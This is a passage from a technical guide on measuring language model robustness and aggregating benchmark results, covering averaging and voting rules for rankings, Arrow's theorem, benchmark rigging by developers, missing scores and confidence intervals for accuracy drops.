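| Word-level changes | 6 | 3.22 / 6.49 | 5.53 / 9.32 | 5.79 / 9.42 |
| Prompt padding | 3 | −0.20 / 1.87 | 0.02 / 0.77 | 9.49 / 21.61 |
| Prompt augmentation | 3 | 1.04 / 1.56 | 4.28 / 4.75 | 5.17 / 14.78 |
| Paraphrasing | 3 | 0.13 / 0.38 | 5.01 / 5.66 | −2.58 / −1.78 |

A large gap between the two figures means that one variant causes most of the drop. Llama's padding result comes mainly from quotation marks, which lower its score by 21.61 points, while spaces and new lines each lower it by less than 4. A developer could largely avoid that problem by removing stray quotation marks.

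When the two figures are close, all the variants reduce performance by similar amounts. GPT-5 lost between 4 and 6 points with every paraphrase and every augmentation. It also lost 3.68 points when spaces were added around punctuation, while no other model lost more than 1.1. Similar losses from such different changes suggest a common cause, perhaps a single benchmark or a difference in how the researchers ran the tests. Readers who saw only the average of 5.13 would have no reason to look for that cause.

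If failures on individual questions have serious consequences, or if users can reword a request until the model complies, the report should add to the default per-item survival over a fixed set of versions. If the tester knows how common each perturbation is in real use, an average weighted by those frequencies is more informative than a plain one.

Testers who add variants later should recalculate the worst cases for older models. Otherwise, a new model tested on twenty variants will tend to look less robust than an old one tested on ten.

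## Combining tasks into one score or ranking

A suite produces a summary for each task, and many papers then combine these into one overall score. If no model is best at everything, the choice of rule can decide which one comes first. In BOSS, the fine-tuned models and gpt-3.5-turbo have these average shifted scores:

| | Sentiment | NLI | NER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 57.5 | 45.5 | 54.2 |
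| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.3 | 48.9 | 38.3 |

The next table applies nine rules to the same results.

| Rule | Fine-tuned models | gpt-3.5-turbo | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 52.4 | 53.5 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
| Geometric mean | 52.1 | 51.6 | Fine-tuned |
| Harmonic mean | 51.9 | 49.8 | Fine-tuned |
| Median task | 54.2 | 48.9 | Fine-tuned |
| Worst task | 45.5 | 38.3 | Fine-tuned |
| Tasks won | 1 | 2 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
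| Datasets won | 4 | 5 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
| Arithmetic mean, corrected for guessing | 36.2 | 40.5 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
| Geometric mean, corrected for guessing | 33.0 | 37.7 | gpt-3.5-turbo |

The ranking can also depend on whether a rule is applied to task averages or to individual datasets. The fine-tuned models rank first by the median of the three task averages, but gpt-3.5-turbo ranks first by the median of the nine datasets, 50.8 to 48.0.

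### Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

Using the arithmetic mean assumes that a point is worth the same in every task. Gpt-3.5-turbo's 15.9-point deficit in NER cancels its 15.8-point lead in sentiment analysis, so its 3.3-point lead in NLI decides the result. That lead comes from ContractNLI and ANLI, and it is fragile because the fine-tuned model scored 37.06 on ContractNLI, where always giving the same answer would probably score 46.29. With that score, the two models' overall means would be nearly equal, at 53.4 and 53.5.

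The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n task scores. It treats equal percentage changes as equally valuable, so it gives more weight to the NER gap, where the better score is 41% higher than the worse one, than to the sentiment analysis gap, where it is 27% higher.

The harmonic mean is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score, and low scores pull it down even more. When the scores are accuracies, it equals the share of all answers that are right if a user submits items in each task until they have the same number of right answers in every task. The arithmetic mean equals this share if the user submits the same number of items in every task, which is probably more common.

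The geometric and harmonic means both work poorly when a score is at or near zero. T5-3B scored 0 on every NER set without training, so its geometric mean is 0 however well it does on other tasks, and its harmonic mean requires dividing by zero. LLaMA-7B averaged 0.15 on the shifted NER sets. Raising that to 0.60 would lift its geometric mean over the three tasks from 6.8 to 10.9, even though its NER performance would still be useless.

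Shavrina and Malykh (2021) argue in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* that the arithmetic mean is the wrong choice for leaderboards. They recalculated the overall scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, using the geometric and harmonic means. The human baseline rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE.

However, the change on SuperGLUE comes from the choice of tasks. The official arithmetic mean covers eight tasks, while Shavrina and Malykh also included two diagnostic sets in their geometric and harmonic means. Their printed scores allow a comparison on equal terms:

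| | Arithmetic mean, 8 tasks | Geometric mean, 8 tasks | Arithmetic mean, 10 sets | Geometric mean, 10 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 89.8 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 88.7 |
| DeBERTa | 90.3 | 89.9 | 88.3 | 87.6 |

DeBERTa scores higher than people on the eight tasks but lower on the ten sets, whichever mean one uses. GLUE also has a diagnostic set, so the same thing may have happened there. On XTREME, another leaderboard in the paper, several models have a harmonic mean above their arithmetic mean, which is impossible if both are calculated from the same scores.

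### Averaging relative drops

As with the *AgentPerturb* results, the overall relative drop depends on whether scores are averaged before or after dividing. Gpt-3.5-turbo's scores average 63.6 at baseline and 53.5 under shift, a relative drop of 16.0%. Calculating the relative drop for each of the three tasks first and then averaging gives 12.8%.

Averaging the scores first gives more weight to tasks with high baselines. NER, where gpt-3.5-turbo's score rose slightly, gets 19% of the weight instead of a third, so it offsets less of the drop in the other two tasks. The fine-tuned models have similar baselines in all three tasks, and their two figures are almost the same, 39.6% and 39.3%.

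With geometric means, the order makes no difference. Gpt-3.5-turbo's relative drop is 13.9% either way. But this doesn't fix the problem of weak baselines.

### Putting tasks on a common scale

Since equal scores in NLI and NER don't mean equal skill, a tester may want to rescale scores before averaging them, for example by correcting for guessing. In BOSS, this correction doesn't change the NER scores, but lowers the NLI scores to 18.3 for the fine-tuned model and 23.3 for gpt-3.5-turbo. That makes the NLI gap between the models much larger in percentage terms, so gpt-3.5-turbo now has the higher geometric mean.

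Corrected scores can also be negative, and geometric means don't work with negative numbers. If a score of 46.29 counted as zero on ContractNLI, the fine-tuned model would score −17.

Another option is to divide each score by a reference score, such as a human score or an older model's. This is risky with the arithmetic mean, because the choice of reference can change the ranking. If the fine-tuned models are the reference, set to 100 on each task, gpt-3.5-turbo averages 101.9 and comes first. If gpt-3.5-turbo is the reference, the fine-tuned models average 104.3 and come first.

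The geometric mean avoids this, because changing the reference multiplies every entry's result by the same number. The fine-tuned models are 1.1% ahead with either reference. For this reason, computer engineers have long used the geometric mean to average speeds relative to a reference machine.

Dividing scores by a reference score can also let a few tasks dominate the average. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes this for Atari games, where researchers divide an agent's score by a human player's. In games such as Atlantis, agents score orders of magnitude more than people, so these games determine most of the mean. Researchers have increasingly reported the median instead, but the mean and median can rank agents differently.

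Min-max scaling sets the worst model in each task to 0 and the best to 1. With only two models, this is the same as counting tasks won, and gpt-3.5-turbo leads by 0.67 to 0.33. But the result depends on which other models are in the table. If the table also included a model that only guesses at sentiment and NLI, scoring 33.3 on each, but gets 40 in NER, the fine-tuned models would lead by 0.80 to 0.67. The new model stretches the scale in sentiment and NLI, which shrinks the gaps between the original models there, but it barely affects the scale in NER.

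Fixed reference points don't have this problem, but using them still assumes that going from guessing to a perfect score is equally valuable in every task. No formula can determine whether that is true.

### Ranks instead of scores

Testers can avoid a common scale by using only the order of the models in each task. The three most common rules of this kind are closely related:

- The mean rank averages a model's positions over the tasks.
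- The Borda count, a voting method from the 18th century, gives a model one point for every model below it in each task and adds up the points.
- The mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the tasks.

If there are no ties, all three produce the same ranking. With n models, the mean win rate is (n − mean rank) / (n − 1).

*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one task decides which system has the best total score. Three systems, A, B and C, have scores on six tasks, and lower scores are better. Their totals are 16.72, 19.61 and 20.23, so A comes first. But their ranks on the tasks add up to 13, 12 and 11, which puts C first. The third task causes this difference because its scores run from 10 to 15, while all the other scores are between 0 and 5. Without that task, the totals also put C first and A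 last.

They also simulated 20 systems with a known true order on 20 tasks, then reversed the order in some tasks. Reversing two to five tasks ruined the ranking by arithmetic mean, while it took ten or eleven to ruin the ranking by their two-level Borda method, which first ranks the systems within each task.

This experiment probably overstates the advantage of ranks. Neighbouring systems are 1 point apart on average in the reversed tasks, but the gap can be much smaller in the ordinary tasks. If it is 0.1, two reversed tasks outweigh the 18 others in the mean (2 × 1 against 18 × 0.1). So the experiment mostly repeats the finding that means are sensitive to scale, and it provides less evidence about tasks that share a scale.

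Ranks have the opposite weakness, because they ignore the size of a difference. Yuan and colleagues also tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with worked examples in the prompt. It beat gpt-3.5-turbo by 0.42, 0.55 and 0.19 points on the three shifted sentiment sets. In a ranking, each of these leads counts as much as the fine-tuned tagger's 18-point lead over gpt-3.5-turbo on CoNLL.

As a partial solution, Dehghani and colleagues mention sorting scores into buckets one point wide and treating models in the same bucket as tied. Text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo would then tie on all three sentiment sets. But the bucket edges are arbitrary, so scores of 74.9 and 75.1 would still count as different.

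Some recent reports give both a combined score and a ranking. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) gives each model's average accuracy and average rank, and EngGPT2-16B-A3B leads the other Italian models on both.

### How a third model can reverse the other two

On the nine shifted datasets, gpt-3.5-turbo beats the fine-tuned models 5–4, so its ranks add up to 13 and theirs to 14. Adding text-davinci-003 changes the order:

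| | Times first | Times second | Times third | Sum of ranks | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, with examples | 5 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 78% |
| Fine-tuned models | 4 | 0 | 5 | 19 | 44% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, zero-shot | 0 | 5 | 4 | 22 | 28% |

The fine-tuned models are now ahead of gpt-3.5-turbo, although neither entry's scores have changed. The new entry beats gpt-3.5-turbo on all nine datasets but beats the fine-tuned models on only five, so adding it lowers gpt-3.5-turbo's win rate more. If tied models share the average of their ranks, the one-point buckets reduce the gap in rank sums from 3 to 1.5, but the order stays reversed.

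This also happens on real leaderboards. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) started with two randomly chosen systems from GLUE and added the other 28 one at a time. The first two swapped order about eight times on average under the Borda count, and never under the arithmetic mean.

The problem contributed to a change in HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tasks use different metrics. CRFM's newer leaderboard, *HELM Capabilities* (2025), ranks them by mean score instead. According to a later paper by Gordienko and colleagues, the team changed the rule because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison and are sensitive to tiny differences in scores.

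### Kemeny consensus and other voting rules

The Kemeny consensus is the ranking of models that disagrees least with the rankings on the individual tasks. Disagreement is the number of times, across all tasks and all pairs of models, that a task puts a pair in the opposite order.

In the three-entry example, ranking text-davinci-003 first, gpt-3.5-turbo second and the fine-tuned models third gives 8 disagreements, because four datasets put the fine-tuned models above both other entries. Swapping the last two entries gives 9. The Kemeny consensus therefore ranks gpt-3.5-turbo ahead of the fine-tuned models, while the Borda count puts the fine-tuned models ahead.

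Colombo and colleagues favour the Kemeny consensus in principle. They cite a proof that it is the only rule with three properties:

- The order of the tasks doesn't matter.
- If two halves of a suite each put one model above another, so does the whole suite.
- A model that beats every other model in head-to-head comparisons comes first.

Three models can be ranked in 6 ways, ten in about 3.6 million and fifteen in about 1.3 trillion, so Colombo and colleagues use the Borda count to approximate the Kemeny ranking. This is usually reasonable, but the BOSS example shows that the two methods can give different rankings even with three entries. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of medical reports, uses the Kemeny method alongside a plain average, and needs a special search procedure when there are many models.

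Rofin and colleagues collected eight voting rules in one tool. Plurality counts only first places. Dowdall gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. A model's Copeland score is the number of models it beats head-to-head minus the number that beat it. Under Minimax, the best model is the one whose heaviest head-to-head defeat is smallest.

All these rules rank text-davinci-003 first in the BOSS example. Copeland ranks gpt-3.5-turbo second, while plurality, Dowdall and minimax rank the fine-tuned models second.

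On GLUE, most of the rules also chose largely the same top systems as the arithmetic mean but ordered the rest differently. Plurality and minimax left 25 and 21 systems tied, so they are unsuitable for full rankings.

The paper also reports low rank correlations with the arithmetic mean, such as 0.41 for the Borda count on GLUE. These are hard to reconcile with its other figures. The Borda count and the mean put the same systems in the top seven and the same systems in the bottom seven. With 30 systems, a correlation of 0.41 would then require the two rankings to order about four fifths of the pairs within the top, middle and bottom groups oppositely. The agreement rates seem more trustworthy than the correlations.

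### Arrow's theorem

No rule based on rankings can avoid all of these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for elections in 1950, and the theorem applies to benchmarks if one treats each task as a voter that ranks the models. Suppose there are at least two tasks and three models, and a rule has to turn every possible set of task rankings into one complete ranking without contradictions. The rule can't meet all three of these conditions:

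- If every task ranks model A above model B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B, and not on any third model.
- There is no single task that always decides the order.

The Borda count breaks the second condition, as the text-davinci-003 example shows. Head-to-head majority, which ranks A above B if A wins on more tasks, meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

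Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a circle in HELM's results for the subject of formal logic. They used metrics instead of tasks as the voters:

| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Shortness of answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Any ranking of the three models therefore places at least one model above another that beats it on two metrics.

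The theorem doesn't apply to the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses scores as well as ranks. When models are ranked by mean score, adding a third model never changes the order of the other two. But averaging assumes that a point in one task is worth the same as a point in another.

### When a consistent ranking is possible

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must work for every possible set of rankings, but real benchmarks don't produce all of them. *Beyond Arrow* identifies three patterns under which head-to-head majority gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's three conditions. Two of the patterns guarantee this only when the number of voters is odd.

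Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be lined up so that, on each dataset, they rank lower and lower moving away from the top one in either direction. With three models, this means that one of them never comes last. The nine BOSS datasets fit the pattern because text-davinci-003 is always first or second. Head-to-head majority therefore gives a consistent ranking, with text-davinci-003 first, gpt-3.5-turbo second and the fine-tuned models third. Adding text-davinci-003 doesn't affect gpt-3.5-turbo's 5–4 win over the fine-tuned models.

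In a group-separable pattern, any set of models can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks every model in one group above every model in the other, though voters may disagree about which group is better. The third pattern is near-agreement, in which any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues checked how common these patterns are in HELM's results for MMLU, a test with 57 subjects. They paired each of 83 sets of models with each of 42 sets of metrics. In 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations, at least one of the three patterns held for every subject. For individual subjects, head-to-head majority produced a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

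These figures are probably too optimistic for robustness suites. Four of the six metrics are variants of the same accuracy measure, so they naturally produce similar rankings. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the share of consistent rankings fell to 80.8%. At least 60 of the 83 sets contained only three to five models, and the patterns became rarer as sets grew. Rankings may also differ more between tasks as different as NLI and NER than between metrics that score the same answers.

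Even so, a failed check doesn't rule out a useful result. On OpenML, a collection of datasets for general machine learning, only 4 of 80 datasets fitted one of the patterns, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others, although some of those others beat each other in a circle. Of the remaining 19, 18 still allowed a shortlist in which every model beat all the models outside it.

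### Training on the test to reach the top

A ranking should also be hard to manipulate. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a suite's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged. They repeated this for every model on two leaderboards and took the median:

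| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 23 |
| Head-to-head majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a developer can concentrate on the tasks where the model has the most room for improvement. A large gain on one task helps less under the mean win rate, because a model can't do better than first place on that task.

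However, the medians describe mid-ranked models, which nobody is likely to push to the top. The share of models that could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer is more relevant. On BIG-Bench Hard, this share was 0.98% under the arithmetic mean, 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under head-to-head majority. Among strong models, the mean win rate is therefore still safer than the arithmetic mean, but head-to-head majority seems at least as good.

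The analysis also keeps the set of models fixed, but a developer who can add entries to a leaderboard has another way to influence win rates. The makers of the fine-tuned models would benefit from an entry like text-davinci-003, which ranks above gpt-3.5-turbo everywhere. When models are ranked by relative drop, a developer can also improve a model's position by lowering its baseline score.

### Which tasks count, and how much

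Choosing tasks is a form of weighting, because a task outside the suite has a weight of zero. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of 55 models on the eight SuperGLUE tasks and averaged them over every possible selection of four. Six different models ranked first across the 70 selections. Almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed in the order of the top three or top five.

Leaving out one task at a time is a simple check for this. On the BOSS averages, gpt-3.5-turbo leads the fine-tuned models by 1.1 points. Without sentiment analysis, the fine-tuned models lead 49.9 to 43.6. Without NLI, they lead by 0.03 points, effectively a tie. Without NER, gpt-3.5-turbo leads 61.1 to 51.5.

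The number of datasets per task also affects the ranking. If BOSS had a fourth shifted NER set and the fine-tuned tagger won on it, the two entries would be tied 5–5 on datasets won, even though the tagger would be no better at finding names.

Rofin and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. In the first, the datasets in a group share one vote, so each of the three sentiment datasets counts for a third of a vote. Gpt-3.5-turbo then has 1.67 votes and the fine-tuned models have 1.33, and another NER win would not change these totals. The second applies the voting rule within each group and then again to the groups' rankings. This also gives groups equal weight, but it ignores the margin of victory within each group, so gpt-3.5-turbo's 2–1 win in NLI counts as much as a 3–0 win would.

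Weighting tasks equally is still a choice, and it rarely matches anyone's needs. The fine-tuned models overtake gpt-3.5-turbo once NER has more than about 38% of the weight, with the rest split equally between the other two tasks. That is only slightly more than the third NER gets under equal weights. Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% would suit a team for which NER is half of the work, and the fine-tuned models then lead by 3.1 points.

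Weights should reflect the intended use, such as each task's share of requests or how serious an error in it would be. Testers should set them before looking at the results, because a small change in them can decide which model ranks first. The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the scores, so correcting the scores for guessing after choosing the weights changes that effect.

No single set of weights suits readers with different needs. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) studies leaderboards based on users' votes between pairs of answers. In one example, users try only the top three of six models, and 40% of them dislike all three, even though they would like one ranked lower. The paper proposes choosing the top models so that large groups of users are represented. For a robustness suite, publishing separate rankings for a few stated uses would be simpler.

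### Missing scores

Averaging whatever scores are available can be badly misleading when some models haven't been scored on every test. Yuan and colleagues also ran gpt-3.5-turbo with worked examples from each test set's own training data, but they couldn't do this for E-NER, the legal set. With examples, the model averaged 46.3 on the other two shifted NER sets, 7.9 points above its zero-shot average of 38.3 on all three. But E-NER was the hardest of the three, and the zero-shot average on the other two is 42.4, so the examples helped by only 3.9 points.

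The safest solution is to compare models only on tests for which they all have scores. If that leaves too few tests, *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) offers a method based on ranks. Suppose a task has scores for models A and B, with A ahead, but none for C. C could be first, second or third, so there are three possible complete rankings. The method uses these in place of the incomplete ranking and then applies the Borda count. If the three rankings have equal weight, C's average rank is 2.

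Filling in missing scores is sensible if the gaps are unrelated to how good the models are. But developers often choose which results to publish, and a developer who expects a model to come last on a test can improve its rank by leaving that test out. A report should therefore mark filled-in scores and check whether the ranking changes when all the missing scores are assumed to be bad.

### The case for no single number

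Averages favour models that are fairly good at everything. As Dehghani and colleagues point out, a model that is excellent at one task and poor at another may rank low even though it is what some users need. A user can also choose a different model for each task. Using gpt-3.5-turbo for sentiment and NLI and the fine-tuned tagger for NER would give an arithmetic mean of 58.8, higher than either entry's own mean.

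Some projects therefore publish no overall score. One is CALAMITA, a suite for Italian with 22 challenges and 95 subtasks. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) uses metrics suited to each task and does not declare a winner among the four models tested. This works well with four models, but readers choosing among 50 will probably calculate their own average, which may be worse than one the project would have published.

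A middle course is to remove only dominated models, which nobody should choose. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The models that remain form the Pareto frontier. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this idea for two safety measures that trade off against each other. Its Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. An average of the two would not show whether a model was too permissive or too cautious.

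In the BOSS example, text-davinci-003 with worked examples dominates zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo on all nine shifted sets, so no choice of weights would rank gpt-3.5-turbo first. Since gpt-3.5-turbo got no examples, this compares two ways of using the models, not just the models themselves. The choice between text-davinci-003 and the fine-tuned models still depends on the task. With many tasks, however, most models will be best at some task, and the frontier may exclude few of them.

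### A decision procedure

1. Decide whether anyone needs an overall result. If users can pick a model for each task, publish the results by task and stop there.
2. Fill in the table as far as possible. If scores are still missing, compare models on the tests they share.
3. Average the shifted scores within each task first, so that tasks with many datasets don't dominate. List any models that another model beats or equals everywhere.
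4. If the suite has a stated use, set the task weights before seeing the results. Put the scores on a scale with fixed end points, such as guessing and a perfect score, and take the weighted arithmetic mean. Avoid min-max scaling.
5. If the scores can't share a scale, compare the models head-to-head. Report the majority ranking if it is consistent. If it isn't, report the model that beats all the others, or the shortlist if there is no such model.
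6. Use the mean win rate or Borda count only for a fixed list of models, and publish the list with the ranking.
7. Calculate the result again with a second rule, and with each task left out in turn. If two models change places, say that their order depends on the method.
8. Combine the baseline scores in the same way and print them next to the shifted scores. If the summary includes an overall relative drop, state whether the averaging came before or after the division.

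## Attaching uncertainty to drops and rankings

Gpt-3.5-turbo's overall lead of 1.1 points in BOSS depends on the averaging rule and the tasks, but it could also be partly due to chance. Another sample of tweets or contracts would have given slightly different scores, and a second run of the same model might have too.

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a score or a drop. If testers repeated a study many times with new items, about 95% of their 95% intervals should contain the true value. The share of intervals that actually contain it is called the coverage.

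### What an ordinary interval includes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. For a score of 90% on 500 items, the standard error is 1.34 points and the interval runs from 87.4% to 92.6%. This takes in only some of the things that could have turned out differently:

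| Source of variation | Does the ordinary interval include it? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Yes, if they are independent | Compare results across items |
| Sampled outputs | Yes, if the model answers each item afresh | Collect several answers per item |
| Prompt wording | No, if all items share one wording | Try several wordings |
| Training seed | No | Train the model several times |
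| Choice of tasks | No | Test on many tasks |

The training seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. An interval for one fine-tuned model therefore describes only that model, not the training method. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models that differed only in their seed. On one benchmark, significant differences between these models were more common than item and sampling noise would explain, while on another they were less common.

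Some testers calculate error bars by running the same questions several times. Wang objects that this ignores the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and therefore calls the intervals reported for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, incorrect. But reruns are enough if the claim concerns only those questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST. According to the summary in NIST's *New Report*, the ordinary interval is valid for accuracy on similar questions in general, but too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself. Robustness claims are usually about tweets or typos in general, so they need this wider interval.

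### Paired answers

Suppose a model answers the same 500 questions twice, first as written and then with typos. It gets 450 right the first time (90%) and 430 the second (86%). Thirty answers change from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right.

Because both scores come from the same questions, the tester can calculate a drop for each question. It is 1 for the thirty lost answers, −1 for the ten gained and 0 for the other 460. The standard error of the average drop is

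√((share of changed answers − drop²) / n) = √((0.08 − 0.04²) / 500) = 1.25 points

The drop is 4 points, with an interval from about 1.5 to 6.5. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the standard error is 2.05 points and the interval widens to about 0 to 8, so the same data no longer rule out that typos do no harm. A reader who has only the two scores has to use the wider interval.

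When a drop is measured between different datasets, the items are not paired. The fine-tuned sentiment model in BOSS scores 15.8 points lower on SST than on Amazon, with an interval for the drop of about 13.2 to 18.4 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from SST, which has 1,067 items compared with Amazon's 38,905.

To claim that one model is more robust than another, a tester needs an interval for the difference between their drops. Suppose a second model loses 2 points on the same 500 questions, also with a standard error of 1.25. The difference between the drops is 2 points and, if the two errors are independent, its interval runs from −1.5 to 5.5. Because that interval includes zero, the results don't establish that the second model is more robust, even though the interval for its own drop includes zero and the first model's doesn't. With the answers to each question, the tester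 could subtract one model's drop from the other's question by question, which usually gives a narrower interval.

Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who don't have those answers. When two language models take the same test, the standard error of the difference between their scores is often about the same as the standard error of one score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between their results on each question. On SST, gpt-3.5-turbo leads the fine-tuned model by 1.9 points, but the rule gives an interval from about −0.6 to 4.4, so the lead may be chance. Wang's evidence comes from comparisons between language models, and a small fine-tuned classifier may agree with them less than they agree with each other.

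### More items or more answers per item

A power analysis estimates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop of δ at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the per-item differences / δ²

If typos change 8% of the answers, as in the example above, detecting a 4-point drop takes about 385 items and a 2-point drop about 1,560. Miller's own example, which uses different assumptions, takes 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) also recommends power analysis when choosing a benchmark.

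Testers can also collect several answers to each question and average them. Miller shows that if a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two thirds of the variance in its score comes from sampling its answers. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but adding more can never cut it by more than two thirds.

The benefit is often greater when comparing models, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models, and pairing removes much of that variation. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that sampling noise usually exceeded the item noise left after pairing. On HumanEval's 164 questions, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to 2–4.

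Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get more stable answers. In his example, a temperature of zero removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance was already 1/4 before the change, so it does not fall, and averaging repeated answers to each question can no longer reduce it.

### Why relative drops have lopsided intervals

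A relative drop has a noisy number in its denominator, which matters most when the baseline is low. For paired answers, a standard approximation works with the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two scores:

SE of ln(shifted / baseline) = √(changed answers / (right answers before × right answers after))

The next table compares the earlier example with a much weaker model. Both models answer 500 questions, lose thirty right answers and gain ten.

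| | Baseline 90%, shifted 86% | Baseline 10%, shifted 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop and interval | 4.0 points (1.5 to 6.5) | 4.0 points (1.5 to 6.5) |
| Relative drop and interval | 4.4% (1.7% to 7.1%) | 40% (17% to 56%) |

The weak model's relative drop is almost useless as a measurement. Its interval also extends 23 points below the estimate but only 16 above, so a single "plus or minus" figure would be wrong.

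Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the central limit theorem, which underlies the ordinary interval, applies directly to averages and differences but not to ratios or F1. Approximations like the one above extend it to these measures but can fail in small samples. If the baseline could plausibly be close to zero, reporting only the absolute drop is better.

### Small test sets

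If a model gets 24 of 25 items right, the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 88% to 104%. If it gets all 25 right, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 24 right answers out of 25 it runs from 80% to 99%, and for 25 out of 25 from 87% to 100%.

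Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods of calculating intervals for accuracy on 80,000 simulated datasets with 3 to 100 items each. At 100 items, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Wilson intervals did well, as did Bayesian intervals, which start by treating every accuracy as equally likely and update on the results.

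The Bayesian method did well partly because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the distribution the method assumes. With other distributions, Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as ordinary ones. The Wilson interval's success is better evidence, though, because the Wilson method doesn't assume any distribution of accuracies.

The clearest disagreement in the recent literature is over when to use the normal approximation for intervals. Miller recommends it for tests with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple cases. Wang considers it good enough above about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues would avoid it below a few hundred, and see little reason to use it even above that, since the alternatives are about as easy to compute. For a single accuracy, there is no good argument against using the Wilson interval by default. For a drop measured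 on a few dozen pairs, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing.

### Noise in the worst case

The worst of many results reflects bad luck as well as real weaknesses. Suppose a tester tries 20 perturbations on 500 items, and the model's true accuracy is 90% under all of them. Each score has a standard error of 1.34 points. The lowest of 20 independent scores falls about 1.87 standard errors below 90% on average, which gives a "worst-case drop" of about 2.5 points even though no perturbation does any harm. The drop would be about 1.6 points with 5 perturbations and 3.4 with 100.

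Real scores are not fully independent, because all the perturbed versions come from the same items. If the items are hard, all 20 scores fall together, and the gap between the average and the lowest doesn't grow. Only answers that flip between versions contribute to the gap. If these flips account for half of the variance, the false drop shrinks from 2.5 points to about 1.8. Averaging over several benchmarks before taking the worst case, as Romanou and colleagues appear to have done in *Brittlebench*, reduces the false drop further.

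One simple check is to run the unaltered items 20 times and note the lowest score, but this doesn't work if the model gives identical answers on every run. Another is to find the worst perturbation on half of the items and measure the drop it causes on the other half. The second half wasn't used to choose the perturbation, so the drop there is a fair estimate of that perturbation's effect, although another perturbation may truly be worse.

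### Versions of one item are not independent

A test with 500 questions in 20 versions each produces 10,000 answers. Treating these answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points at 90% accuracy. That is far too small, because a model that can't answer a question will probably fail most versions of it.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if versions of the same item are no more alike than versions of different items, and 1 if they always get the same result. With V versions per item, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

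design effect = 1 + (V − 1) × ρ

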